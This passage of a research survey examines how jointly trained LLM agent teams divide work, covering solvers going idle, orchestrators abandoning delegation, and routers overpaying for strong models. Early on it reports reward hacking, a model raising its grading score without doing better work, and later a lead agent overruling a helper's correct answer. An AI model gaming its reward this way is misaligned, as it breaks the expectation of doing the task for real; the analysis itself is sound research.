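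Zhang and colleagues tried scoring every turn with a separate grading model, but training collapsed after 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work. However, their formula adds the grade to the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities instead of to the advantage, where one would expect it. If the code did the same, the collapse is weak evidence against grading individual turns.

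### Thirty-six runs with other divisions of labour

A shared reward does not leave a role blank in every design. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained three systems on mathematics and programming problems:

- In the evaluator-generator system, a generator answers and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with a critique. On mathematics, the generator has up to three attempts.
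- In the voting system, three voters answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- In the orchestrator-worker system, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained either one set of weights for all roles or a separate set for each kind of role. They tested 36 combinations in all, running each once. Every role in a run received the same final reward and started from the same base model, so the roles had no initial capability gap.

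All 36 runs improved on the untrained system. A harder test is whether the roles gained anything from learning together. For that, Zeng and colleagues trained one model alone, placed it in every role of the same system and compared the results. The table shows how many percentage points joint training with separate weights gained or lost against that single model:

| System | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Code, 0.6B | Code, 1.7B | Code, 4B |
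|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator-generator | +6.7 | +9.1 | +3.3 | +4.0 | +3.1 | −9.0 |
| Voting | −3.6 | +0.7 | −2.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Orchestrator-worker | −1.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −6.4 |

Only the evaluator-generator system gained consistently, though it lost badly on code at the largest size, where the run ended after 160 steps. With shared weights, 15 of the 18 runs scored below the single model, and the largest gain was 2.1 points. For most of these systems, training one model well and using it everywhere worked at least as well as training a team.

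Even the evaluator-generator system's lead on mathematics depended on a limit of 5,120 tokens per response. When Zeng and colleagues gave the single model one response of up to 15,360 tokens, it came within 1.2 points of the jointly trained pair at 1.7 billion parameters and beat it by 1.1 points at 4 billion, using about half as many tokens. The pair kept a clear lead only at 0.6 billion, where it scored 4.9 points higher but used more than three times as many tokens.

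### A generator that relies on its evaluator

The evaluator-generator pair did learn a joint strategy. The evaluator learned to send back attempts that had hit the token limit, and the generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right. On mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of first attempts that hit the limit rose from 4% to 60%. First-attempt accuracy fell from 47% to 40%, but final accuracy rose from 48% to 75%. The first attempts that the generator finished were right 98% of the time.

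The generator had learned to use the extra attempts that the evaluator would give it, so it would seem to have become worse at mathematics if a developer tested only its first attempt. The system needed those retries, and it scored only 40% when Zeng and colleagues accepted every first attempt.

The evaluator was less essential. In a removal test, Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule under which the generator continued whenever it hit the length limit. At 4 billion parameters, accuracy was 74.9% with the rule and 75.2% with the trained evaluator. At 1.7 billion, the rule scored higher, 60.4% against 57.6%, although the difference was within noise. The trained evaluator appeared to be contributing, since it wrote verdicts and critiques throughout, but the length check worked equally well.

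At 0.6 billion parameters, the rule scored 5.2 points lower, apparently because the evaluator began solving the problems it was assigned to check. The pair recovered from a wrong first attempt on 408 problems, and on 344 of them the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did. The proportion was much lower in the larger models, at 88 of 293 recoveries with 1.7 billion parameters and 34 of 503 with 4 billion. A likely reason for the apparent takeover is that the evaluator's reply gave the pair more room to reason.

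### When copying is useful work

The orchestrator-worker system's trained synthesizer also gave very short replies. At 4 billion parameters with separate weights, it gave just an answer, with no reasoning, in 41% of cases. Where the workers had a single most common answer, it returned that answer 519 times out of 523. ReMA's solver also copied, but it repeated the only answer in the conversation, while the synthesizer was in effect taking a vote, which no individual worker could do. A short or copied reply therefore doesn't by itself show that a role is idle.

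The same synthesizer later did more of the solving. Between steps 60 and 180, the share of problems that at least one worker solved fell from 69% to 47%, while the share that only the synthesizer solved rose from 0.5% to 15.6%. By step 180, those problems made up about a quarter of the system's correct answers. In some of them, the synthesizer probably completed a worker's unfinished solution, since 62% of worker outputs had hit the token limit by then. Because the whole team received the reward, 42% of the workers' wrong outputs earned it.

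The evidence suggests that the workers declined first, for some reason other than the synthesizer crowding them out. In the setup with separate weights, the three workers share one set of weights, which the training software updated three times per step, once for each worker. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar decline among the voters and tested its causes at 1.7 billion parameters. Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline and raised the system's best accuracy from 50.9% to 60.9%. Scoring each voter on its own answer instead of using a shared reward did not prevent the decline.

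### How the length of a reply affects learning

When several roles share weights, one role can dominate the updates to them. The training formula averages over the tokens of each reply, so a token in a short reply counts for more than one in a long reply. Updates from the many tokens of a long reply also partly cancel out. The aggregator in the voting system writes one reply for every three from the voters, so its share of the gradient would be 25% if every reply contributed equally. On mathematics at 1.7 billion parameters, where its replies averaged 163 tokens and the voters' averaged 2,241, its share was between 76% and 90%. At 4 billion parameters, it was above 90%. On code, where the replies were about equally long, its share stayed between 15% and 33%.

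So the voters learned slowly. Zeng and colleagues corrected for this by scaling each reply's contribution by the average length of replies in that role. The shared-weight system then achieved most of its improvement by step 136 instead of step 281, nearly as fast as with separate weights. With this change, however, its accuracy later fell by 14.5 points, a problem the separate-weight system also had.

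ReMA's formula also averages over the tokens of each turn, and the roles share weights. A ten-token copy from the solver therefore counts as much as a 500-token plan, so each token in the copy counts 50 times as much as a token in the plan. This could make the solver's short replies change quickly during training, for better or worse. The theorem about turns leaves out this plausible source of asymmetry between the roles, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure it.

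### Separate models trained on the same reward

Models with separate weights can still fail to cooperate. *JoMoHa* trains two models of about 9 billion parameters each, one to write the harness and the other to solve tasks within it. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, training them in long alternating phases first raised the success rate from 83.0% to 90.5%, then lowered it to 31.5%.

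When two saved versions of the solver were tested without a harness, success was 82.5% for the earlier version and 48.0% for the later one, so the solver itself had lost ability. Adding the same harness to both lowered the earlier version's success by 4 points and the later version's by 17, so the partner was still active and the system would have done better without it. In one task, the later solver cleaned a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns by itself. With the harness, it ran out of time because the program failed to register that the sponge was clean and kept sending the solver back to wash it.

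Training both models on each attempt avoided the collapse but reached only 88.5%, slightly below the 89.5% from training the solver without a learned harness. The full method reached 97.0% with four adjustments, including updating the solver three times for every two updates to its partner and giving each model's value estimator information about the conditions of the collaboration. In a cross-test of saved versions, the final solver succeeded on 91.5% of tasks without a harness, and its partner's latest harness raised that by 5 points to 96.5%.

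A simpler option is to train only one role. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) compared training the planner with the actor frozen to training both roles through shared weights. Training the planner alone gave 68.3% success on Amazon tasks, against 48.8% for joint training. The two methods tied at 58.5% on map tasks, and joint training did better in one of the other two comparisons, 42.9% to 38.1%. The differences may be due more to the shared weights than to the shared reward. The results don't show how much of the task the trained planner left for the actor.

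### Models of different sizes

None of these experiments tests whether a stronger planner takes over more of a weaker solver's work. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses "capability gap" to mean a mismatch between a planner and an executor that developers have trained separately. Both start from the same base model. The method rewards plans that make the correct tool calls more predictable to the executor, then trains the executor on its own actions after a larger model has corrected them. With Llama-2-7B, this raised the average on three familiar benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.1%. Neither model learns from the final outcome alone. The planner could still take over the executor's work, because a plan that spelled out the tool calls would make them very predictable.

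*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* trains models of different sizes together, but each model attempts the whole problem, so neither has a separate role that the other could take over.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) comes closest. In its search system, a verifier passes a question to either a search agent or an answer agent. One version uses a 7-billion-parameter verifier with 3-billion-parameter search and answer agents, and another uses 7-billion-parameter models throughout. The method calculates a separate baseline for each agent. Suppose a team succeeds on 80% of attempts, but only 40% of those that involve the search agent, because the verifier calls it for hard questions. With one team baseline, the search agent's advantage would average −1 however well it searched, making its updates noisier. A separate baseline brings that average to zero. This makes training steadier, but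 the agents still share a reward, so it does not remove the 7-billion-parameter verifier's incentive to do more itself. Comparing the two versions' accuracy would not show whether the verifier did more.

No published study appears to have trained a planner and solver on one outcome reward while varying the capability gap between them and tracking which one did the work. An experiment could test this by pairing one planner with solvers of several sizes. Zhang and colleagues' results for models trained alone give a rough idea of what to expect. Their models averaged 45.7% with 3 billion parameters, 55.1% with 7 billion and 58.1% with 14 billion. If these were success rates on the delegated step, and 5% of handoffs lost something essential, a 14-billion-parameter planner would gain about 3 percentage points by taking over from an equal solver, 6 from the 7-billion model and 15 from the 3-billion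 model. Takeover should then happen faster with the smallest solver. If it happened equally fast with all three, the order of turns, the instructions or the training formula would explain it better than the capability gap.

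## Lead agents that stop delegating, and lead agents that do not

In a planner-solver pair, the solver always gets a turn, even if it writes nothing, whereas an orchestrator can choose not to create any subagents. This makes takeover easier to count with an orchestrator, but the published counts vary. One video model almost stopped calling its helpers within seven training steps, while a model trained as a whole team was still using specialists after 200. In nearly all of these experiments, the helpers were copies or earlier versions of the lead agent.

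### Serial collapse in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, to act as an orchestrator that can run many subagents at once. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls it "serial collapse" when an orchestrator falls back to working alone although it could use helpers. The report describes this as a local optimum, a strategy that small changes don't improve even if a larger change would. An orchestrator new to delegating probably gives vague instructions and combines the results badly, so its first attempts score worse than solo work, and training discourages delegation before the orchestrator has learned to do it well.

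Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen checkpoints (earlier saved versions of the model), and training treated their replies as outside information, like search results. Moonshot did this to avoid the instability of training all the agents together and the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of working out which agent caused a success or failure. To save computing, it started with small subagents and switched to larger ones later. The orchestrator was therefore probably more capable than its subagents at first, but the report includes no measurement of that gap and no comparison of how much work went to subagents of each size.

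The reward added two bonuses to task success:

reward = task success + λ₁ × bonus for creating subagents + λ₂ × bonus for finished subtasks

The bonus for creating subagents encourages delegation, and the bonus for finished subtasks discourages "spurious parallelism", the creation of subagents that serve no purpose. Moonshot reduced the multipliers on both bonuses, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over training so that the final orchestrator would optimize only for task success.

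In an invented example, an orchestrator and its subagents each succeed at a step 80% of the time, and 5% of handoffs fail. Solo work then succeeds 80% of the time and delegation 76%. A bonus of 0.1 for delegating makes delegation the better choice, but solo work becomes better again once the bonus fades below 0.04. The subagents are frozen and can't improve, so even perfect instructions would only raise delegation to 80%, the same as solo work. The orchestrator can learn how to delegate from the bonus, but delegation needs some other advantage to remain worthwhile once the bonus is gone.

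In K2.5, a limit on steps probably did this. Moonshot counted "critical steps", which include only the slowest subagent in each group that runs at the same time:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose a task requires 20 facts, and each takes three steps to look up. An orchestrator working alone needs 60 steps. Five subagents working in parallel on four facts each need 12 steps, and the orchestrator adds one step to create them and one to answer, for a total of 14. If one subagent gets 12 facts and the others get two each, that subagent needs 36 steps and the total rises to 38. With a limit of 30 steps, the solo orchestrator finds at most ten facts, while the evenly divided team finds all 20.

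Kimi's launch post describes this as a bottleneck that makes sequential work impractical. Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent can hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or reading very long documents. The prompts contained no instruction for the orchestrator to use helpers, but the tasks strongly favoured using them.

### Does delegation survive when the bonuses fade?

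A graph in the technical report shows accuracy and the level of parallel work both rising gradually during training. If the bonuses alone had sustained delegation, parallel work should have fallen as they faded, but it didn't. The main text doesn't give the bonus schedule, though, so it isn't clear how long the orchestrator trained without bonuses. The limit on critical steps also stayed in place. The graph is therefore evidence that delegation can continue after a bonus fades while a step limit still favours parallel work, but not that task success alone would sustain it.

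The final test scores have similar problems. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% without. But a single agent that could discard its history scored 74.9%, a gain of 14.3 points compared with 17.8 from subagents. Much of the apparent benefit of subagents could therefore come from having less clutter in the context. The orchestrator also had little choice about delegating, because it was limited to 15 steps while each subagent was allowed 100, according to the notes to Kimi's launch post.

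WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, is better evidence because the orchestrator also had up to 100 steps. Subagents raised the orchestrator's score from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The trained orchestrator benefited from its subagents, although the scores don't measure how it divided the work.

The main text of *Kimi K2.5* describes serial collapse but reports no run without the bonuses, so it does not show how quickly or how often the collapse happens. In May 2026, Zhang treated Moonshot's figures as self-reported and not reproduced by outsiders.

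### Avalon-M1 and its shared advantage

Moonshot froze the helpers partly to avoid the credit assignment problem. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained every agent and did not try to separate their contributions. One model with 120 billion parameters plays both the orchestrator, called the CEO, and the specialists that the CEO hires, up to eight at a time. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the others' full records. Every token an agent generates receives the same advantage, based on the team's total reward. Training ran for 200 steps on 147 environments, including software, finance, science and games.

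A flat shared advantage left the solver idle in ReMA, and a team of nine has more agents that could go idle. Zarov and colleagues rely on a deadline to make parallel work worthwhile. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five by the end, and the team kept whatever reward it had earned when time ran out. They focused on tasks that reward partial progress, such as coding tasks scored by the share of software tests passed. A team gets no extra reward for finishing before the deadline.

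The reward also penalized teams that hired too few specialists. Each attempt had a hiring budget, and the penalty grew with each unfilled place, so a CEO with a budget of eight that hired five specialists was penalized for three unfilled places. The penalty was meant to force the model to learn to work in an organization. The number of specialists hired is therefore weak evidence of whether the deadline made hiring worthwhile. The work the specialists did is better evidence, because the penalty depended on how many were hired and not on how much they contributed.

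### Who does the work in an Avalon-M1 team

Early in training, the specialists typically all reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO more often hired specialists with lead titles. In 15 software-building environments, Lead Engineers made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. On EdgeBench, a separate test with long research and engineering tasks, titles containing "lead" rose from about 2% of hires to 8.2%.

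A Lead Engineer in these teams builds more than it manages. It makes twice as many production tool calls as the other specialists and spends 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others. The other specialists read its record 15 times as often as they read one another's. The share of the CEO's opening plans that divided implementation by component also fell from 71% to 36%, while the share that gave the code to one main builder and used others for testing and review rose from 22% to 49%.

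The CEO kept delegating, but implementation became concentrated in one specialist. This resembles a partial takeover within the team, since specialists that might each have written a component now test or review another agent's code. A capability gap can't explain it, because every agent has the same weights. Having a single builder may avoid the work of fitting separate pieces together. The other specialists stayed active, and the share of teams with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Removing the reviewers would show whether their reviews improved the result.

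Some evidence suggests that the reward itself favoured coordination. On long tasks late in training, attempts with very little or a great deal of coordination scored below their group's average. The best-scoring large teams spent 15–20% of their working time on coordination. Teams with eight specialists averaged about 30%, so they may have been coordinating too much.

### What the extra agents add

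Zarov and colleagues compared teams with two alternatives that also use extra computing. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team with up to eight hires. In the other, eight agents attempted the task separately, and the same model picked one result. The table shows five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with up to eight hires | Single agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate attempts |
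|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (coding) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

The team had a large lead over the ordinary single agent on IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, but a single agent that thought for longer came within 0.2 points of the team. Across the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, longer thinking recovered about four fifths of the combined gain. It recovered only 1.4 of the 8.7 points on BrowseComp-Internal, where eight separate attempts did better than the team. JobBench is the clearest case for dividing the work, because neither longer thinking nor separate attempts matched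 the team there.

The team scored below a single agent on two coding benchmarks and only 0.6 points above it on a third, ProgramBench. Team size may partly explain this, since a team with up to two hires scored 35.3% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, teams of every size tested scored below the single agent.

The stronger argument for teams is speed. The paper estimates that, excluding delays from busy servers, a team took 48 minutes per IMO-ProofBench-Advanced problem, while the single agent with longer thinking took 132. Over 12 benchmarks, the team reached a similar average score in about a third of the time.

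These comparisons may understate what a single agent could do, because about 90% of the training tokens came from teams and Zarov and colleagues did not train a single-agent model with the same amount of computing. Adding helpers also does not automatically raise scores. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model as Avalon-M1, scored lower as an eight-hire team than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks when both setups used Avalon-M1's tools. Avalon-M1 probably learned to use a team through training, although Nemotron's team may have scored lower just because Nemotron was unfamiliar with the tools.

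### DeepSeek's collaboration bonus

According to Zarov and colleagues, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty added to the team's outcome reward. A collaboration bonus can encourage spurious parallelism, as in K2.5. Unlike Avalon-M1's deadline, a latency penalty makes finishing sooner worthwhile even when plenty of time is left.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which a lead agent creates teammates that stay available for further work. A new teammate can start without any history or with a copy of the lead's completed turns. The copy could reduce the information lost in a handoff, but it makes the context longer. All agents edit the same files and see one another's changes immediately.

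In tests, the finished model benefited from teamwork on only some tasks. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams of ten with the same number of independent agents on eight tasks. Teams led on three, though on one of those their lead shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100. The two groups tied on three others. Independent agents led on a formal mathematics task and on a browser security task, though on the security task both groups eventually reached the maximum score. Because these tests used one finished model, they can't show what the collaboration bonus or the latency penalty contributed.

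### A video model that stopped calling its helpers

*ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a lead agent that nearly stopped calling its helpers during training. The lead first sees an overview of a long video as still frames. It can then ask helpers to look closely at particular stretches, and each helper returns a written summary. The helpers use the lead's current weights, but training updates those weights only on what the lead writes. After learning from example transcripts, the model made 2.50 calls per attempt. Under ordinary GRPO, with rewards for accuracy and correct formatting, the number fell to nearly zero within seven training steps.

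The overview often contained enough to answer the question, so calling a helper brought no extra reward. During training, the model also often switched to a different tag for its calls or left tags unclosed, and the software couldn't read them, so some of the lost calls may have been failed requests for help. But a different model with near-perfect formatting also made no calls during training, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

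Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. One stabilized the formatting. The other varied the overview between 4 and 64 frames, so that the lead sometimes couldn't see enough to answer alone. The full method used both, along with a reward for well-formed calls. The accuracy figures here are simple averages over six sets of test results:

| Training | Calls per attempt during training | Average accuracy |
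|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts only | 2.50 | 59.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 59.9% |
| GRPO with stabilized formatting | 0.19 | 60.1% |
| GRPO with a varying overview | 1.36 | 59.4% |
| Full method | 0.21 | 60.9% |
| Full method without the reward for calls | 0.04 | 59.7% |

As with ReMA, the collapse did not show in average accuracy. The version that delegated most often after GRPO was also the least accurate.

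The number of calls in training is also a poor guide to what the final model does. With the full method, the model averaged only 0.21 calls to its helpers per attempt in training, but in testing it asked for at least two video clips at once on 94.1% of questions. In training, the model picked words with some randomness, which disrupted the formatting, while in testing it always picked the most probable word.

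### Newer coding agents need less help

Helpers can also become less useful as a single agent gets better at the whole job. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models without training any of them. The agents had to rebuild whole programs and were scored on the share of hidden tests each program passed. The study compared an agent working alone with one that could create subagents running the same model.

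On 16 hard tasks, subagents raised the average score by 8.8 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Without subagents, GPT-5.6 worked for an average of 32 minutes before stopping, GPT-6 for 19 and GPT-6.1 for 67. GPT-6.1 was the only one of the three that worked longer alone than with subagents. On a task called atlas, the single agent's score rose from 47% with GPT-5.6 to 88% with GPT-6.1, and adding subagents to GPT-6.1 raised its score by only 2 more points.

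The older model, GPT-5.6, had often stopped too early. One extra sentence telling a single GPT-5.6 agent to start by examining the original program's behaviour raised its average by 6.7 points, which was most of the gain from subagents. The sentence raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. The same sentence did little for GPT-6 and slightly lowered GPT-6.1's score. At least with GPT-5.6, much of the apparent benefit of dividing the work came from more checking.

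Lyu and colleagues also tested a real capability gap, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna as its helpers. On two sets of 30 randomly chosen tasks, these teams scored 65.3% and 74.0%, while Sol alone scored 67.7% and 76.2% and cost less. These score differences are small, given that two runs of the same setup on one task differed by about 7 points on average. The lead's instructions let it decide whether to delegate, and it delegated in every run. This is the opposite of serial collapse, because the lead kept delegating when it would probably have done better alone.

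Untrained leads sometimes kept web search work that they should have delegated. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that had no web access but could pass factual questions to a copy that did. The leads answered 21% of the questions from memory. On facts newer than the models' training data, accuracy averaged 64% when the lead could choose whether to delegate and 75% for a single agent that could search directly. In one case, the lead overruled a helper's answer about a book's publication date and used its own memory instead. A lead can therefore take over work because it overestimates what it can answer from memory, even if no training has rewarded it for taking over.

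### Deadlines, weights, frozen helpers or the task?

The contrast between K2.5 and Avalon-M1 is weaker than it first appears. K2.5 had bonuses for delegating, Avalon-M1 had a penalty for hiring too few specialists, and both had a limit that favoured parallel work. The two systems differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, ran the best-controlled comparison of frozen and trained helpers. They started with one model that could already delegate web research, then trained it in three ways on the same questions. All three rewarded only a correct final answer, with no bonus for delegating or speed. Two of them repeat the choices made for K2.5 and Avalon-M1. The third used a judge model to rate each helper's report, so that a useful report could not lose credit when the team failed and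 a misleading one could not gain credit when it succeeded.

| Training | Accuracy on BrowseComp | Critical steps per question | Speed-up from parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Lead trained, helpers frozen | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Lead and helpers trained on a shared advantage | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| Lead and helpers trained, with reports judged | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

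The speed-up is total steps divided by critical steps, so it would equal 1 if nothing ran in parallel. It stayed above 1.35 in every trained version, so none of them ended up working alone. Preserving delegation therefore doesn't require frozen helpers, a bonus or a reward for speed, at least when the model already delegates before training. But the speed-up doesn't show whether the parallel work was useful. Without the judge, both kinds of training left accuracy slightly below the starting point.

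Freezing the subagents may even strengthen the orchestrator's incentive to take over. In the earlier example, the orchestrator and its subagents both succeeded 80% of the time, and taking over gained 4 percentage points. If training raises the orchestrator's success rate to 90% while the subagents stay at 80%, the gain rises to 14 points. If they share weights, the subagents improve too, and the gain is only 4.5 points. This suggests that sharing weights reduces the incentive to take over, but no experiment here compares shared and separate weights while holding everything else fixed. Yang and colleagues used shared weights and the calls to subagents still disappeared, so sharing weights isn't enough to keep an orchestrator delegating.

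Every published training run of K2.5 and Avalon-M1 had a time or step limit, so the effect of a deadline on learning is also untested. Zarov and colleagues did vary the research time for a nearly finished version of Avalon-M1. A single agent did better than a team when given three minutes, but the team did better with five, ten or 20. A very short deadline can therefore favour solo work, because a team needs time to hire and plan.

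The type of task seems to matter most, although no experiment isolates it completely. Giving the video model a varying overview raised its calls from 0.02 to 1.36 per attempt, apparently because it could no longer answer every question alone. The full method also varied the overview, but when Yang and colleagues removed its reward for making calls, the model almost stopped making them, so making help useful may not be enough if the model rarely asks for it successfully.

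Evidence from Avalon-M1 also supports this. The amount of code grew roughly in proportion to the number of specialists raised to the power 0.66 on open-ended tasks, and to the power 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification or a single answer. By these estimates, eight specialists would write 3.9 times as much code as one on an open-ended task, but only 1.9 times as much on the other kind. More code isn't necessarily better, and the estimates don't account for the CEO's own contribution.

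None of the training experiments measured a capability gap between the lead and its helpers. The only measured gap was between Sol and Luna, which Lyu and colleagues did not train. If Luna helpers lower the score, training Sol on those scores would teach it to stop delegating to them, and the team would do better.

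## Routers and cascades meant to save money

A router or cascade selects which model answers a whole query, whereas an orchestrator splits up a task. Developers use routers and cascades because a cheap model can answer many queries well enough. One model is usually clearly more capable than the other. The models that answer are usually frozen, and developers train or tune only the rule that divides queries between them. A takeover therefore happens when the rule sends the strong model queries that the weak one could have answered.

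### How each one decides

A common router design works like this:

1. An encoder turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A small trained network uses those numbers to predict how well each model would answer.
3. The router rules out any model whose predicted cost exceeds the budget.
4. It sends the query to the highest-scoring model that remains.

A cascade needs a way to judge the cheap model's answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys the options. Some cascades use a separately trained scorer, and others have the cheap model check its own work. In programming, the cheap model can write tests along with its code, and the score is the share of tests the code passes. If the score is below a threshold, the query goes to the strong model. A cascade has better information than a router because it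 evaluates an actual answer, but it adds the cost of running the cheap model on every query.

### What a cascade costs

Suppose a cheap call costs 1 and a strong call costs 20. The average cost per query is:

cascade: 1 + 20 × share passed on

router: 1 × share kept + 20 × share sent to the strong model

| Share of queries going to the strong model | Cascade | Router |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4.8 |
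| 40% | 9 | 8.6 |
| 70% | 15 | 14.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 19.05 |
| 100% | 21 | 20 |

If the cheap model costs 1 unit per query and the strong model costs 20, a cascade that passes 40% of queries to the strong model costs 9 units per query on average, less than half the price of using the strong model for everything. At 95%, the cascade costs 20 units per query and saves nothing. Above 95%, it costs more than using the strong model alone.

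A cascade stops saving money when the share of queries it sends to the large model reaches 1 minus the ratio of the small model's price to the large one's. This break-even share falls as the prices get closer. *Gatekeeper* (2025), which adjusts a small model's confidence so that a cascade sends the right queries to the large model, considers a small model that needs 20% of the large one's computing. At that ratio, the cascade saves nothing once it sends on 80% of queries.

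*Gatekeeper* calls it excessive deferral when a system passes the strong model requests that the small model could have handled. Suppose the small model answers 70% of queries correctly, only the strong model can answer another 20%, and neither can answer the last 10%. If each call costs 1 for the small model and 20 for the strong one, a perfect rule would pass on 20% of queries, at an average cost of 5 per query. A rule that passes on 40% would cost 9 and couldn't be more accurate.

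*Language Model Cascades* (2024) trains the rule for passing queries to the large model after both answering models are fixed. On tasks with right and wrong answers, a training example counts as worth passing on only if the large model got it right and the small one got it wrong. Queries that both models get wrong stay with the small one.

### Routers that send nearly everything to GPT-4

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) tested routers on RouterBench, which records the answers and costs of 11 models on tasks such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming. As the budget increased, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A router that saw every model's result in advance and picked the cheapest model with the best result would have sent GPT-4 fewer than 20% of the queries.

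No real router could match that figure, because doing so requires knowing which models will guess correctly. If ten cheaper models each guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. But lucky guesses probably don't explain most of the difference. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked a similar benchmark by sampling each model ten times and taking the majority result. The perfect router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. A model that consistently picks the right option for a bad reason would still pass that check.

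These routers can favor the strong model because they treat the budget as a cap on what a query may cost and ignore cost differences below the cap. Suppose a router predicts that the strong model has a 90% chance of answering an easy query correctly and a cheap model has an 88% chance. If the strong model's price is above the cap, the router picks the cheap model. If it is below the cap, the router picks the strong model for a gain of 2 percentage points, even at 20 times the price. A loose budget therefore has the same effect as setting the price of computing to zero in the earlier worked example.

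A router could overpay on 94.7% of RouterBench queries, because at least two models with different costs gave acceptable results. Lai and colleagues also tested Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model that they did not train for the task. With no budget limit, when Jev picked a model whose answer was acceptable, a cheaper one would have done just as well 97.66% of the time. Its instructions were to ignore cost, so this result would be expected.

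### The average that carries the bias

A lack of concern for cost explains why a router might be indifferent between two equally good models. It doesn't explain why the router would consistently choose the expensive one. To find out, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into two parts:

score for this query = the model's average score over all queries + a query-specific part

They then had routers choose using only one part at a time, and measured how often the scores favoured the more expensive model. An unbiased router's scores would favour it about 50% of the time.

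| Type of router | Full score | Average only | Query-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts each model's performance) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (looks up similar past queries) | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranking (learns which model beats which) | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification (predicts the winning model) | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

The preference for expensive models comes from the average, and it disappeared when Lai and colleagues removed that average. Classification routers had little preference to begin with, because their averages depend on how the training labels were built and how ties were broken.

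This can happen when a router's predictions regress towards each model's average. Suppose the strong model answers 80% of all queries correctly and the cheap one 60%, but both have a 95% chance on a particular easy query. If the router can't judge that query's difficulty well and its predictions fall halfway between 95% and each average, it predicts 87.5% for the strong model and 77.5% for the cheap one, a 10-point gap that doesn't exist.

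The last column of the table also suggests that the routers had learned little. On a query where two models do equally well, accurate full scores would be equal. The cheap model has the lower average, so its query-specific part would have to be higher to make up the difference, and that part alone would strongly favour the cheap model. Figures close to 50% suggest that the query-specific part was too weak to do so.

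Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and similarly found that routers mostly learned which models are good in general. On RouterBench, the 15 best methods scored within 0.23 percentage points of one another, and looking up similar past queries worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Most of the gap between these routers and a perfect one came from queries that few models could answer, for which the model with the best average score is often the wrong choice. Combining ten times as much training data with larger encoders and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

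### How the diagnosis changed

Lai and colleagues first published this work in February 2026 as *When Routing Collapses*. In that version, they called the behaviour "routing collapse" and attributed it to a mismatch between training and use. Routers learn to predict a score for each model, but the decision depends on which score is highest. When two scores are close, a small prediction error can reverse their order.

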